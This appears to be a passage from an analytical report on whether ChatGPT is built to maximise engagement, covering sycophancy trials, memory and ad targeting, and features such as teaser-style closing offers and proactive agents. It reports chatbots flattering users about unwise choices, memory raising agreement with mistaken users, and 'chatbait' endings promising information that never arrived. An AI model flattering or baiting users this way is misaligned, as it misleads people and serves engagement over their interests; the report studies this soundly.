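Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Some used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for 12 sessions, and the rest used none. Each session was about something unwise the user was considering in their personal life, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic group consistently rated the chats as more helpful, and felt better after them, than the other two chatbot groups did.

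The sycophantic group also felt increasingly understood, even though the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. People's usual preference for asking friends and family for personal advice was modestly weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its social life (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of seven), but did not spend less time with other people.

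About 16% of the people assigned to a chatbot did not finish all 12 sessions. The dropout rate did not differ significantly between the three styles, so being challenged for three weeks did not noticeably drive people away. But the researchers paid participants, with a bonus for completing every session, so dropout is a poor guide to whether people would keep using the chatbot without payment.

In a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions and asked them to talk with it every weekday. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people came to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. Participants never found the friendly versions more helpful.

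However, participants kept wanting the chatbot even as they came to like it less. Over the month, they became sadder about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the friendlier versions. People who had used a friendly version also scored about 6 points higher, out of 100, on interest in seeking AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues estimated that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a friendly version rather than a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern.

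This complicates OpenAI's argument that retention should follow real benefit more closely over a year than over a week. The fading appeal supports the argument, since a short test would overestimate how much people enjoy a friendlier model in the long run. But if people keep wanting the model even as they enjoy it less, they could keep returning just as often. The trial could not show whether this happens, because participants returned on a schedule.

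*Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study, reports that people who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them at a follow-up, with the odds nearly doubling for each one-unit increase in intensity. Using a chatbot for companionship or confiding in it did not significantly predict continued use once the researchers accounted for intensity. The researchers did not measure flattery, and heavy users may simply have had more reason to continue.

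The most direct evidence about ChatGPT itself comes from OpenAI insiders' accounts of how HH and GPT-4o affected daily use. These accounts include no figures and can't be used to separate the effects of flattery from those of other improvements.

Academic trials are also too small to detect the effects that matter to OpenAI. If 60% of people return on a given day, a trial with 340 people in each group would often miss a difference of less than about 10 percentage points. OpenAI can detect a difference of half a point, and even that would mean millions more visits a day. The company could find out whether flattery causes return visits by running an A/B test for several months on versions that differ only in how much they flatter.

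There is therefore good evidence that users approve of flattering assistants, as long as the flattery isn't too obvious. Users are also more likely to say they would reuse a flattering assistant than a neutral or critical one, but more flattery gives no such advantage over an assistant that already flatters. It is plausible but unproven that flattery makes users actually return, and no published experiment shows that candor retains them better.

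### What the OpenAI and MIT studies found about heavy use

If flattery does bring people back, it matters whether more use is bad for them. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab examined this in two related 2025 studies.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, surveyed more than 4,000 users and used software to search over 3 million conversations for signs of emotion. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the strongest of these signs, so an average across all users would reveal little about this group.

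The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a month-long experiment in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

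On average, the people who had spent the most time with ChatGPT by the end of the month were lonelier, socialized less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and used it more compulsively. These links remained after the researchers accounted for people's starting scores. The largest link was with emotional dependence, where the regression coefficient for daily time was 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 on a four-point scale for loneliness.

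The results do not show that spending more time with ChatGPT caused these problems, because participants decided for themselves how long to talk beyond the minimum. At least three explanations fit the same data:

- Long conversations may replace time with other people and make someone lonelier.
- Someone who becomes lonelier may turn to ChatGPT for company.
- Another event, such as a breakup, may cause both the loneliness and the long conversations.

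Accounting for starting scores doesn't remove the second and third explanations. Someone might feel fine on the first day, go through a breakup in the second week and then talk with ChatGPT for 20 minutes every evening. The starting score wouldn't reflect the breakup, so in the data the extra conversations would seem to predict the person's loneliness. Researchers would have to randomly assign people different amounts of use to separate the explanations.

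The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly on average during the month, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused the drop.

The researchers did randomly assign the voices, which gives stronger evidence of how a chatbot's style affects time spent. People used the engaging voice for 6.16 minutes a day on average, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. The slower pace of spoken conversation may partly explain the gap between voice and text, but it cannot explain the gap of about 36 seconds a day between the two voices. The engaging voice led to more small talk and fewer factual questions.

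Spending more time with ChatGPT did not necessarily make people more dependent on it. At a given amount of use, people who used the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than those who typed, although this difference was smaller among heavier users. Most participants barely exceeded the required five minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who choose to talk with ChatGPT for hours.

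### Why use does not reveal value

Even perfect data on return visits would not show whether ChatGPT had helped people. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, using a mathematical model of media platforms. In the model, people have inconsistent preferences and sometimes act on impulses they would not endorse on reflection. The company running the platform wants to make its users better off but can observe only what they do.

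In a simplified, invented example of this idea, a person asks a chatbot a question and gets 10 points of value from the first answer. Each further exchange subtracts 1 point, because they would rather be doing something else. After each answer, there is a probability *p* that impulse makes them continue anyway, so the expected number of extra exchanges is *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

| Chance that impulse wins | Exchanges per visit | Value of a visit to the user | Would they open the app again on reflection? |
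|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| 80% | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | Yes, just barely |
| 95% | 20 | −9 | No |

As the company makes the conversation harder to leave, engagement rises from 2 exchanges to 10 while the value of a visit falls from 9 points to 1. The company can't see this decline in its usage data. Then one more change makes the value of a visit negative, and the person stops visiting altogether. People also quit suddenly in a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, who compare this to going "cold turkey".

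More engagement can also be good for users. Suppose OpenAI improves its answers so much that each follow-up adds 1 point instead of subtracting 1, and the person who had five exchanges per visit now has ten. The visit is then worth 19 points. A more flattering model could also produce ten exchanges, by raising the chance that the person continues on impulse from 80% to 90%, but that visit would be worth only 1 point. OpenAI would see the same increase in both cases, so it would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as asking people a week later whether the time had been well spent.

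Flattery may be harder to correct than the problem in the model. The person in the example knows what a visit is worth and eventually quits, but Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the validating chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Someone who leaves a conversation wrongly convinced that a friend was at fault may value the conversation highly and might well say in a survey that the time was well spent.

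## Memory and personalization

In most experiments on flattery, the chatbot has no information about the user beyond the current conversation. ChatGPT usually has more because it carries information between chats. This memory can make its answers more useful, but it can also make users slower to switch to a competitor and may make ChatGPT more likely to agree with them.

### How ChatGPT's memory works

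Memory is text about the user that ChatGPT's software stores and gives to the model along with a question, without changing the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the text can come from past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Saved memories are individual facts that the user asks ChatGPT to remember or that it stores unprompted.

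ChatGPT draws on past chats through a background process OpenAI calls "dreaming", which combines information from many conversations and updates it over time. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a note that someone is going to Singapore in July, which later becomes a note that they went there.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites leaked system prompts as evidence that assistants such as ChatGPT usually add a set of memories to the hidden instructions at the start of each conversation. For example, a note that the user is a vegetarian would come before their request for a recipe. ChatGPT can also look up older chats, but OpenAI says it does this only when the extra context is likely to improve a reply.

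ChatGPT had only saved memories until April 2025. OpenAI has since made four main changes:

- **April 10, 2025:** ChatGPT began to draw on all of a person's past conversations, at first for Plus and Pro subscribers.
- **June 3, 2025:** Free users got a lighter version that used recent conversations, as OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) notes in a later update.
- **January 2026:** Plus and Pro subscribers got a tool that searches their whole chat history, according to Tech Edt's *ChatGPT gains full chat history search for Plus and Pro users*.
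- **June 2026:** OpenAI rebuilt memory around dreaming and added a summary that users can read and correct. It started with American Plus and Pro subscribers and planned to include Free and Go users within weeks, after cutting the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth.

Users can see part of what ChatGPT remembers. The summary gives an overview, and a "Sources" link below a reply may show which chats or files contributed to it. OpenAI says neither is complete. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) used invented personas to audit ChatGPT and four other assistants. It found that the memory visible to users revealed 20% less information on average than the assistants had stored.

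Deleting a fact can take several steps. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but leaves the original source in place. To fully remove a saved memory, a person has to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any copies in files or connected apps. People can also switch memory off, but this does not delete their chats, and OpenAI may still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

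### More useful answers

In one of OpenAI's examples, a person asks what to buy for their underwater photography setup. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and they have to work out what is compatible, whereas with memory it recommends a part that fits the camera they discussed before.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that memory has improved considerably. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the scores for the 2025 and 2026 systems:

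| Test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Memory of this kind can reduce the time people spend in ChatGPT and still bring them back more often, because they have less to explain for each task and can start the next one more easily. It also gives OpenAI a legitimate reason to want people to use ChatGPT often. The company wrote in its announcement of the April 2025 change that "the more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes."

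As OpenAI describes them, the three tests measure whether ChatGPT correctly uses what it remembers, but not whether it can tell when to disregard a memory, such as one that records only the user's side of an argument.

### The cost of leaving

Someone who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about their job, diet and family would have to repeat much of it to a new assistant. In December 2025 Altman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that OpenAI wanted to build "infinite, perfect memory". Kantrowitz concludes in *I Spoke With Sam Altman* (2025) that this could make it extremely hard to leave ChatGPT. He also reports that Altman believes people will get to know an AI, invest in it and stay. Altman expected companies that connect their data to OpenAI to be "pretty sticky too".

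OpenAI lets people export their chats, but is less clear about whether they can export memories. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says the download contains a person's chat history and "other relevant account data", without mentioning memories. The download can take up to seven days to arrive and isn't available for Business or Enterprise accounts. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* says that uploading old chats to a new account does not transfer memories or custom instructions.

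Competitors help users transfer what ChatGPT has learned about them. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes a prompt that Anthropic gives new Claude users to paste into ChatGPT. The prompt asks ChatGPT to write out everything it has stored or learned about the user, who then pastes the answer into Claude. Google added a similar tool to Gemini in March 2026 and also lets people upload their exported chats, according to *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026). At launch, Google's tools were not available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland.

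A rival therefore no longer has to start without any information about a new user. The pasted summary may be incomplete, since ChatGPT may not answer the request in full, but the exported chats contain much of the material from which ChatGPT built its memory. For now, memory is probably more of an inconvenience than a barrier to people who want to leave. YipitData found that people who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude were much more likely to keep only Claude, which is consistent with this, though these people already had a history with both.

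Switching from ChatGPT to another assistant could take more effort as memory draws on more sources. A person can copy a list of preferences in a minute, but reconnecting their email, files and other apps takes longer.

### Memory and agreement

In May 2025, OpenAI knew of some cases where memory had worsened sycophancy, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Researchers have since tested many models for this effect.

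Memory can make ChatGPT more likely to agree with an opinion that the user didn't state in their question. Suppose a user complains that their sister is selfish, ChatGPT stores this, and the user later asks whether to invite her on a family holiday. A reply that treats the complaint as fact would reinforce the user's view. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls this failure "memory-induced sycophancy" and notes that using a memory is not sycophantic in itself.

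For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers condensed each student's chats into a memory profile, then asked five models for advice on ten conflicts in which Reddit readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

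| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with a memory profile | Change with the full chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

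For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the chats it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. If so, a company could reduce the problem by changing the instruction while keeping the memories.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect in a larger experiment, which gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user just before the message increased such agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile matching the message.

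The increase over having no context shrank to 2.4 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message. If ChatGPT places memories at the start of a conversation, they may therefore influence its first replies most.

Pulipaka and colleagues report far higher numbers. On 200 test cases about stored beliefs or traits, the median failure rate across 18 models was about 97%. GPT-4o failed 88% of the cases and GPT-5.2 failed 59%, the lowest rate of any model. The researchers had searched for cases that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any of three replies was bad, so these rates do not show how often memory distorts ordinary answers. But failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so the memories caused much of the problem.

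They also found it hard to keep the benefits of memory without the extra agreement. One filter gave the model only memories that closely resembled the question. At its strictest setting, it cut the average sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%, but the failure rate on questions that required a memory rose from 20% to 97%. Instructing models to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat a user's opinions as facts worked better.

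These experiments suggest that personal context makes many models more agreeable, which goes further than OpenAI's statement of May 2025. They also suggest that the effect is weaker in OpenAI's later models than in GPT-4o. But none of the experiments tested ChatGPT's own memory system, and the newest OpenAI model they covered was GPT-5.2. OpenAI could measure the effect of ChatGPT's memory by switching it off for a random subset of consenting users and comparing how often ChatGPT agrees with mistaken users in each group.

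### Personality and warmth settings

Memory adapts ChatGPT to a person automatically, whereas personality settings let people choose its conversational style. After users complained in August 2025 that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI expanded these settings. By October, people could pick from several personalities, and by January 2026 they could also adjust its warmth and enthusiasm.

Altman told Kantrowitz that people like a chatbot to "be warm to them and be supportive", and that he planned to give them a lot of freedom to choose how close they get to it. He also said ChatGPT would not pressure people into exclusive relationships, though he expected some competitors' products to do so.

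Settings have an advantage over training on user reactions. If OpenAI trains its model on thumbs-up ratings, people who enjoy flattery can make ChatGPT more flattering for everyone. A person who turns up the warmth in settings changes only their own ChatGPT, at least until OpenAI uses data about popular settings to shape its next model. People can also choose a setting in advance, so it may match their considered preferences better than a rating given during a conversation.

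But people can change the warmth setting at any time, including just after ChatGPT has told them something unwelcome. Those who most want reassurance are likely to choose the warmest option. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some people wanted a friendly chatbot more over time even as they liked it less. They might keep the warmth high without benefiting from it.

A personalization setting matters more if it changes the advice as well as the tone. Suppose someone exhausted by their job asks whether to quit tomorrow without another one lined up. A warm and honest reply might sympathize and still advise them to wait, while a flattering one would tell them to trust their instincts.

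Tone and advice are hard to separate in practice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. ChatGPT's warmth setting may work through instructions instead of training, so its effect could differ. Researchers could check by asking ChatGPT the same questions at the highest and lowest warmth and comparing how often it corrects a mistake.

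Letting users choose ChatGPT's tone is a good answer to the complaint that GPT-5 was cold. It addresses the concern about flattery only if ChatGPT is equally willing to disagree at every setting. Otherwise, OpenAI is letting users choose how much ChatGPT flatters them, and their wish for approval is what caused the problem in April 2025.

### Ads based on past chats and memory

Memory also has a use that brings the user no better answers. On the Free and Go plans, it can help OpenAI choose ads.

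When ad personalization is on, OpenAI can choose ads using a person's current conversation, past chats, memories and earlier responses to ads. The current conversation includes ChatGPT's personalized replies, so a remembered detail in a reply can affect the ad below it. When personalization is off, OpenAI relies on the current chat and basic information such as general location and language. A separate switch controls whether past chats and memory can be used for ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* reports that this switch was unavailable on an account with memory turned off.

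Ad personalization was probably on by default when ads launched in the United States. Intelligibberish's blog post *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026) says it was. OpenAI's help page shows a picture of the settings with both switches on but does not state the default. However, Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI will ask people to opt in before personalizing their ads. It does not specify a country, so the default may vary by region. OpenAI says personalized ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

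Advertisers receive totals for views, clicks, spending and conversions. OpenAI says they never receive a user's chats, memories, name, email address or precise location. If someone messages a business through an ad, the business sees only those messages.

Clicking an ad can still give the advertiser a clue about the user's conversation. OpenAI lets advertisers describe the conversations in which they want each group of ads to appear, and add tracking codes to their links. A lender could use one code for ads about wedding costs and another for ads about home repairs, then use the code to guess what a visitor had been discussing. The guess could be wrong, because OpenAI does not guarantee that an ad will appear in the conversations an advertiser describes. If the visitor then applied for a loan, the lender could link the guess to their name.

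Memory makes what people disclose more valuable to OpenAI because one detail can affect many later ads. Someone who mentions in March that they are expecting a baby might see an ad for a family car when they ask about vehicles in June. Without memory, OpenAI could use that detail only in the conversation where it came up. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of participants' ChatGPT memories, found that 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it and 52% contained psychological information.

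OpenAI has not published how much memory improves its ads. If memory increased clicks by half and advertisers paid the same per click, ad revenue at December's pace would rise from $3 billion to $4.5 billion a year, or by about $1.40 a year for each weekly user who does not pay. In the earlier example of a light user, keeping a Plus subscriber for one more month was worth $17, about 12 times as much. OpenAI therefore probably gains more per person affected when memory keeps a subscriber than when it improves a free user's ads, but there are far more free users.

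This incentive rewards getting users to disclose personal information, which OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent does not cover. A person can reveal a pregnancy, a new job and a planned move in two minutes. ChatGPT could encourage such disclosures with follow-up questions. Those questions would also improve its answers, so it would be hard to tell from a conversation which purpose a question served.

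OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about sensitive subjects such as health. It does not say on its help page whether a memory from one of those conversations can influence an ad in another chat. People who want ChatGPT to remember them without using those memories for advertising can turn off past chats and memory in their ad settings.

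## Features that start or prolong conversations

OpenAI can also change how much people use ChatGPT by adding features around the conversation. Some lengthen a visit, which raises time spent and the number of messages, while others bring people back on another day, which raises the number of daily users.

The table sorts the main features by their likely effect. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄*, the product's release notes.

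| Feature | Likely effect on use | Who could use it | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing offers | Prolong a chat | Everyone | OpenAI toned them down in March and May 2026 |
| Pulse | Starts a visit | Pro subscribers | September 2025 to about July 1, 2026 |
| Scheduled tasks | Start a visit or make one unnecessary | All consumer plans, with tighter limits on Free | Expanded in June and August 2026, still available |
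| Dots | Start visits and finish work outside them | Pro and Business Premium at launch | Since September 2026 |
| Group chats | Bring in other people | Free, Go, Plus and Pro | November 2025; no new ones since July 9, 2026 |
| Yearly recap | Creates an occasion to visit | Users in six countries | December 2025 |
| ChatGPT Work | Shortens a user's active time | Plus and higher plans on web and mobile | Since July 2026 |
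| Adult mode | Would probably have prolonged chats | Verified adults | Never launched |

### Closing offers

A closing offer is a line at the end of an answer that proposes something more, often beginning "If you want, I can…". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the March 3 launch announcement for a new default model, contains a useful offer and a dubious one. In the useful one, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot, and the model gives a formula, then asks for the distance and type of bow. It needs those details to calculate anything specific, so the question saves the user from working out what to supply.

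In another example, a user asks about the biggest baseball signing of the winter. The model answers at length, then offers to explain why the offseason felt quiet, "which is actually an interesting signal about MLB's next phase". The offer hints that the user is missing something without saying what. The model could have included the point in its answer if it mattered.

In that post, OpenAI compared the old and new models' responses to four requests. Both models ended every response except the poems by inviting a reply. OpenAI praised the new model's smoother style but did not comment on the endings, so the people who picked these examples evidently did not see the invitations as a flaw.

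MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a Reddit discussion on March 7 in which people shared ChatGPT answers with endings that read like clickbait. An answer about a shaggy haircut ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make", and another offered to reveal a "life changing hack". Some users said that when they accepted such offers, the promised information never came or did not exist. OpenAI did not respond to MediaCat's request for comment.

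On March 16, OpenAI said it was updating GPT-5.3 Instant to improve the tone of its follow-ups and reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". In its one-sentence note, OpenAI didn't give a cause or say how often teasers had appeared before or after the change. In May, OpenAI said that the next default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, would ask fewer unnecessary follow-up questions.

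Some people suspected that reinforcement learning had taught the models to write teasers. MediaCat raised the similar possibility that people in testing had replied more often to teasers, which led ChatGPT to use them more. The blog post *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* offers evidence against this explanation. It tested several GPT-5 models without a system prompt by asking "How can I rake my yard?", a question that often drew teasers on ChatGPT's website. None of the 450 answers contained one. If one answer in 100 had normally contained a teaser, the chance of seeing none would have been about 1%.

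On the website, the author got a teaser from a question on March 16 but not from the same question on March 17. Teasers also seemed to appear in several models at once and then disappear from all of them. That pattern suggests a change to the shared system prompt, although the author calls this explanation speculative and allows that training may have made the models easily prompted to write teasers. The author also does not say when the 450 runs took place. If they came after OpenAI's update, the company might already have fixed the models.

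If a system prompt caused the teasers, OpenAI may have had a commercial reason for writing it that way, or the teasers may have been an unintended effect. No public evidence shows that OpenAI asked for teasers or chose them because they increased replies.

OpenAI also had little to lose by removing them, since a longer chat adds computing costs but usually little revenue.

Users have some control over the offers ChatGPT makes at the end of its responses, but the controls are unreliable. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* recommends turning off "Follow-up suggestions" in the mobile app. The web version had no such switch, so the writer added a custom instruction, which reduced the offers but didn't end them. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, the writer tried a setting that seemed relevant and the instruction "Do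 not ask follow-up questions", but neither worked. The writer then succeeded by telling ChatGPT never to end a response with a question.

### Suggested messages and voice

OpenAI has since added suggestions outside the answer. From August 2026, some paying users saw ideas on ChatGPT's home page based on their past conversations and connected apps. In October, OpenAI began testing predictions of a user's next message in Codex. The predictions are on by default for eligible Pro users, who can accept one with a single key and edit it before sending. They don't count toward the user's allowance, but sent messages do. The predictions might save users typing or lead them to request work they otherwise wouldn't have.

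OpenAI also said in August that Free and Go users would get unlimited text conversations, subject to safeguards against abuse. A free user who accepts several closing offers in a row is therefore less likely to run out of messages. That user has less reason to subscribe, but OpenAI has more chances to show them ads.

Subscription revenue is only weakly linked to time spent, but voice is an exception because OpenAI limits it by the hour. Since September 2026, Plus subscribers have had up to three hours a day with the GPT-Live-1 voice model. The $100 Pro plan allows 15 hours and the $200 plan has no limit. Someone who wants to talk for four hours a day has a reason to upgrade. Probably few people talk that long, but OpenAI said in November that voice use had nearly doubled since it introduced the new model in July. It did not say whether it was counting people, conversations or minutes.

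By contrast, when a voice conversation running in the background of the mobile app seems inactive, ChatGPT checks whether the user is still there and ends the session if nobody answers.

### Tests for retention-seeking behavior

Researchers have built tests of whether chatbots try to hold on to their users, but the tests measure different things. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral with 660 prompts written to elicit six kinds of manipulative behavior. Other language models judged the replies. One kind is "user retention", which the researchers define as trying to create a sense of friendship with the user. Meta's Llama 3 70B did this in 97% of the relevant conversations.

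That result shows that a model can readily act like a friend when a prompt invites it to, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-4o. DarkBench would also miss the teaser about haircuts, because the teaser doesn't present the model as a friend.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests whether models' replies to 368 prompts reinforce companionship, maintain boundaries or do neither. Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common than those that maintained boundaries in all four models tested: Gemma-3, Phi-4, Claude-4 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

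The author of the blog post on engagement bait ran the most relevant test of closing offers. Eight models answered a random selection of general questions from a public benchmark, again without a system prompt. GPT-5 mini sorted the 864 answers. It labeled three as bait, but the author read them and disagreed, leaving none. Ordinary offers to do related work were common:

| Model | Answers tested | Share with an unrequested offer |
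|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% |

Two small OpenAI models made far more offers than any competitor, while GPT-5.3 Chat made them at a rate close to that of the Claude models. The gap between OpenAI's own models suggests that frequent offers depend on how a company trains a particular model and aren't common to all capable assistants. The samples are too small to rank the Claude models, and the rates may differ in ChatGPT, where OpenAI adds its own instructions. The test also didn't measure whether people found the offers useful.

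### Daily briefings, scheduled tasks and texts

On September 25, 2025, OpenAI launched Pulse as a preview for Pro subscribers. Each night ChatGPT researched subjects based on its memory of the user, past chats and feedback, and the next day it presented the results as visual summaries. Users could rate the summaries with a thumbs up or down, request subjects for the next day, or open a summary and ask questions about it. Pulse updated once a day, which gave users a reason to return daily but did not give them an endless feed.

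OpenAI announced the end of Pulse on June 17, 2026, and gave Pro users 14 more days of access. The company moved its proactive updates into scheduled tasks, which run a request at a set time or watch for a change. Users can still get a daily briefing, but they now have to request it.

In August, OpenAI gave Free users up to three active scheduled tasks, each running at most once a day. Plus and Pro users can also have a task respond to an event, such as a new email. Monitoring tasks are supposed to notify the user only when there is something worth reporting, and tasks may pause if the user ignores them for a while. Both rules reduce unnecessary notifications, and the second also saves computing power.

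A scheduled task can lower or raise use. Someone who checks ChatGPT every morning for concert tickets could set up an alert and stay away until the tickets go on sale. But a scheduled news briefing might lead a person who didn't follow the news in the morning to open it every day. If OpenAI counts opening a briefing as use, that person becomes a daily active user without asking any new questions.

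On September 29, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that can start conversations. A user gives a dot a continuing goal, and it works on a computer in the cloud between conversations. In October, some American Pro users became able to text their dot, which can also text them first with updates it selects as relevant. By November, a dot with access to someone's health data could suggest another time for a workout after a meeting interfered.

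For the first month, OpenAI did not count dots toward users' plan allowances, so people could get used to them at no extra cost. A text from a dot about a canceled flight clearly helps, but a text every afternoon about whatever the dot finds to mention resembles a social media notification. The agent now decides what is relevant. OpenAI has not published how many texts dots send, or how often people act on them or silence them.

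### Group chats, invitations and the yearly recap

Group chats let several people talk with one another and ChatGPT in the same conversation. OpenAI began a pilot in New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan on November 13, 2025. A week later it opened the feature to all logged-in users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. MacRumors (2025) reported that a group could have up to 20 people and that anyone with the link could invite others. ChatGPT determined from the discussion when to reply. OpenAI said that messages between people did not count toward usage limits, and that each ChatGPT reply counted only toward the limit of the person it answered.

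EMARKETER, a market research firm, saw group chats as a way to deepen engagement, since a service becomes harder to leave when friends or colleagues use it too. Invitations could also recruit new users. Yet OpenAI stopped allowing new groups on July 9, 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says the company wanted a simpler product and still plans to make ChatGPT more collaborative. People can read their old group chats, and outside the UK they can keep sending messages in them for now. OpenAI published no usage figures. The feature may have failed to attract people or cost too much to maintain.

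ChatGPT's newer collaborative features favor paying customers. In November, Plus users gained access to Space, where people can edit pages and presentations together. Someone on the Free plan cannot open a shared page, so an invitation to Space gives them a reason to subscribe, whereas a group chat invitation could bring in a free user. OpenAI also directly rewards Codex users for recruiting others. Since June, when someone accepts an eligible user's invitation and sends a first message, both can receive a reset of their usage limits.

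OpenAI released its yearly recap, *Your Year with ChatGPT*, on December 22, 2025, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India. It summarized the themes of a person's conversations and included usage statistics. People had to turn on memory and chat history to see it, and had to have used ChatGPT a minimum amount to get the full version. OpenAI had not announced a 2026 edition in its release notes by the end of November.

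In the essay *Ask Anything*, one user describes learning that they were in the top 0.1% by activity and that ChatGPT had classed them as a "Strategist", one of several types that "all sound equally flattering". A ranking like this presents heavy use as an achievement, regardless of what the person got from it. But the feature is optional and appears only once a year, so it can have only a small direct effect on use, apart from encouraging people to share their results and keep memory on.

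According to MediaCat, the analyst Benedict Evans inferred from the recap's statistics that 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under 20 a week. The average in August was about 30 a week. People who joined during the year had less time to reach 1,000, but the figures still suggest that a minority of users sends a large share of the messages. OpenAI therefore has far more light users to bring back than heavy users whose conversations it could prolong.

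### Features that shorten use

ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, is an agent that researches, uses connected apps and produces finished documents. In August, OpenAI let it act on some websites where the user has signed in, for instance to book an appointment at a vehicle licensing office. OpenAI says people can hand over a task "and step away while it keeps working". This reduces the user's active time, although the agent may use much more computing than a chat would.

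Smaller changes also remove steps. Since January 2026, people have been able to tap a highlighted name in an answer to see key facts without asking another question. Quick answers, introduced in April, respond faster to common factual questions. Since October, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still working, then add findings without another prompt. OpenAI had earlier introduced reminders to take a break during long chats (9to5Mac, 2025).

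These features count against the idea that OpenAI tries to lengthen every visit. They fit its interest in return visits, since a quicker answer makes the next question easier to ask. However, saving users time is not always better for them. In January, OpenAI reduced how long one model reasoned by default because users preferred faster replies. The company said it wanted to balance speed and quality, but people notice a delay more easily than a slightly worse answer.

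In at least one case, OpenAI has said that it treats continued use as a sign of quality. Since August, ChatGPT has ranked plugins, which connect it to other services, partly by whether people keep using them after installation. Continued use is a better guide to quality than the number of installations but, like return visits to ChatGPT, it does not show why people come back.

### The planned adult mode

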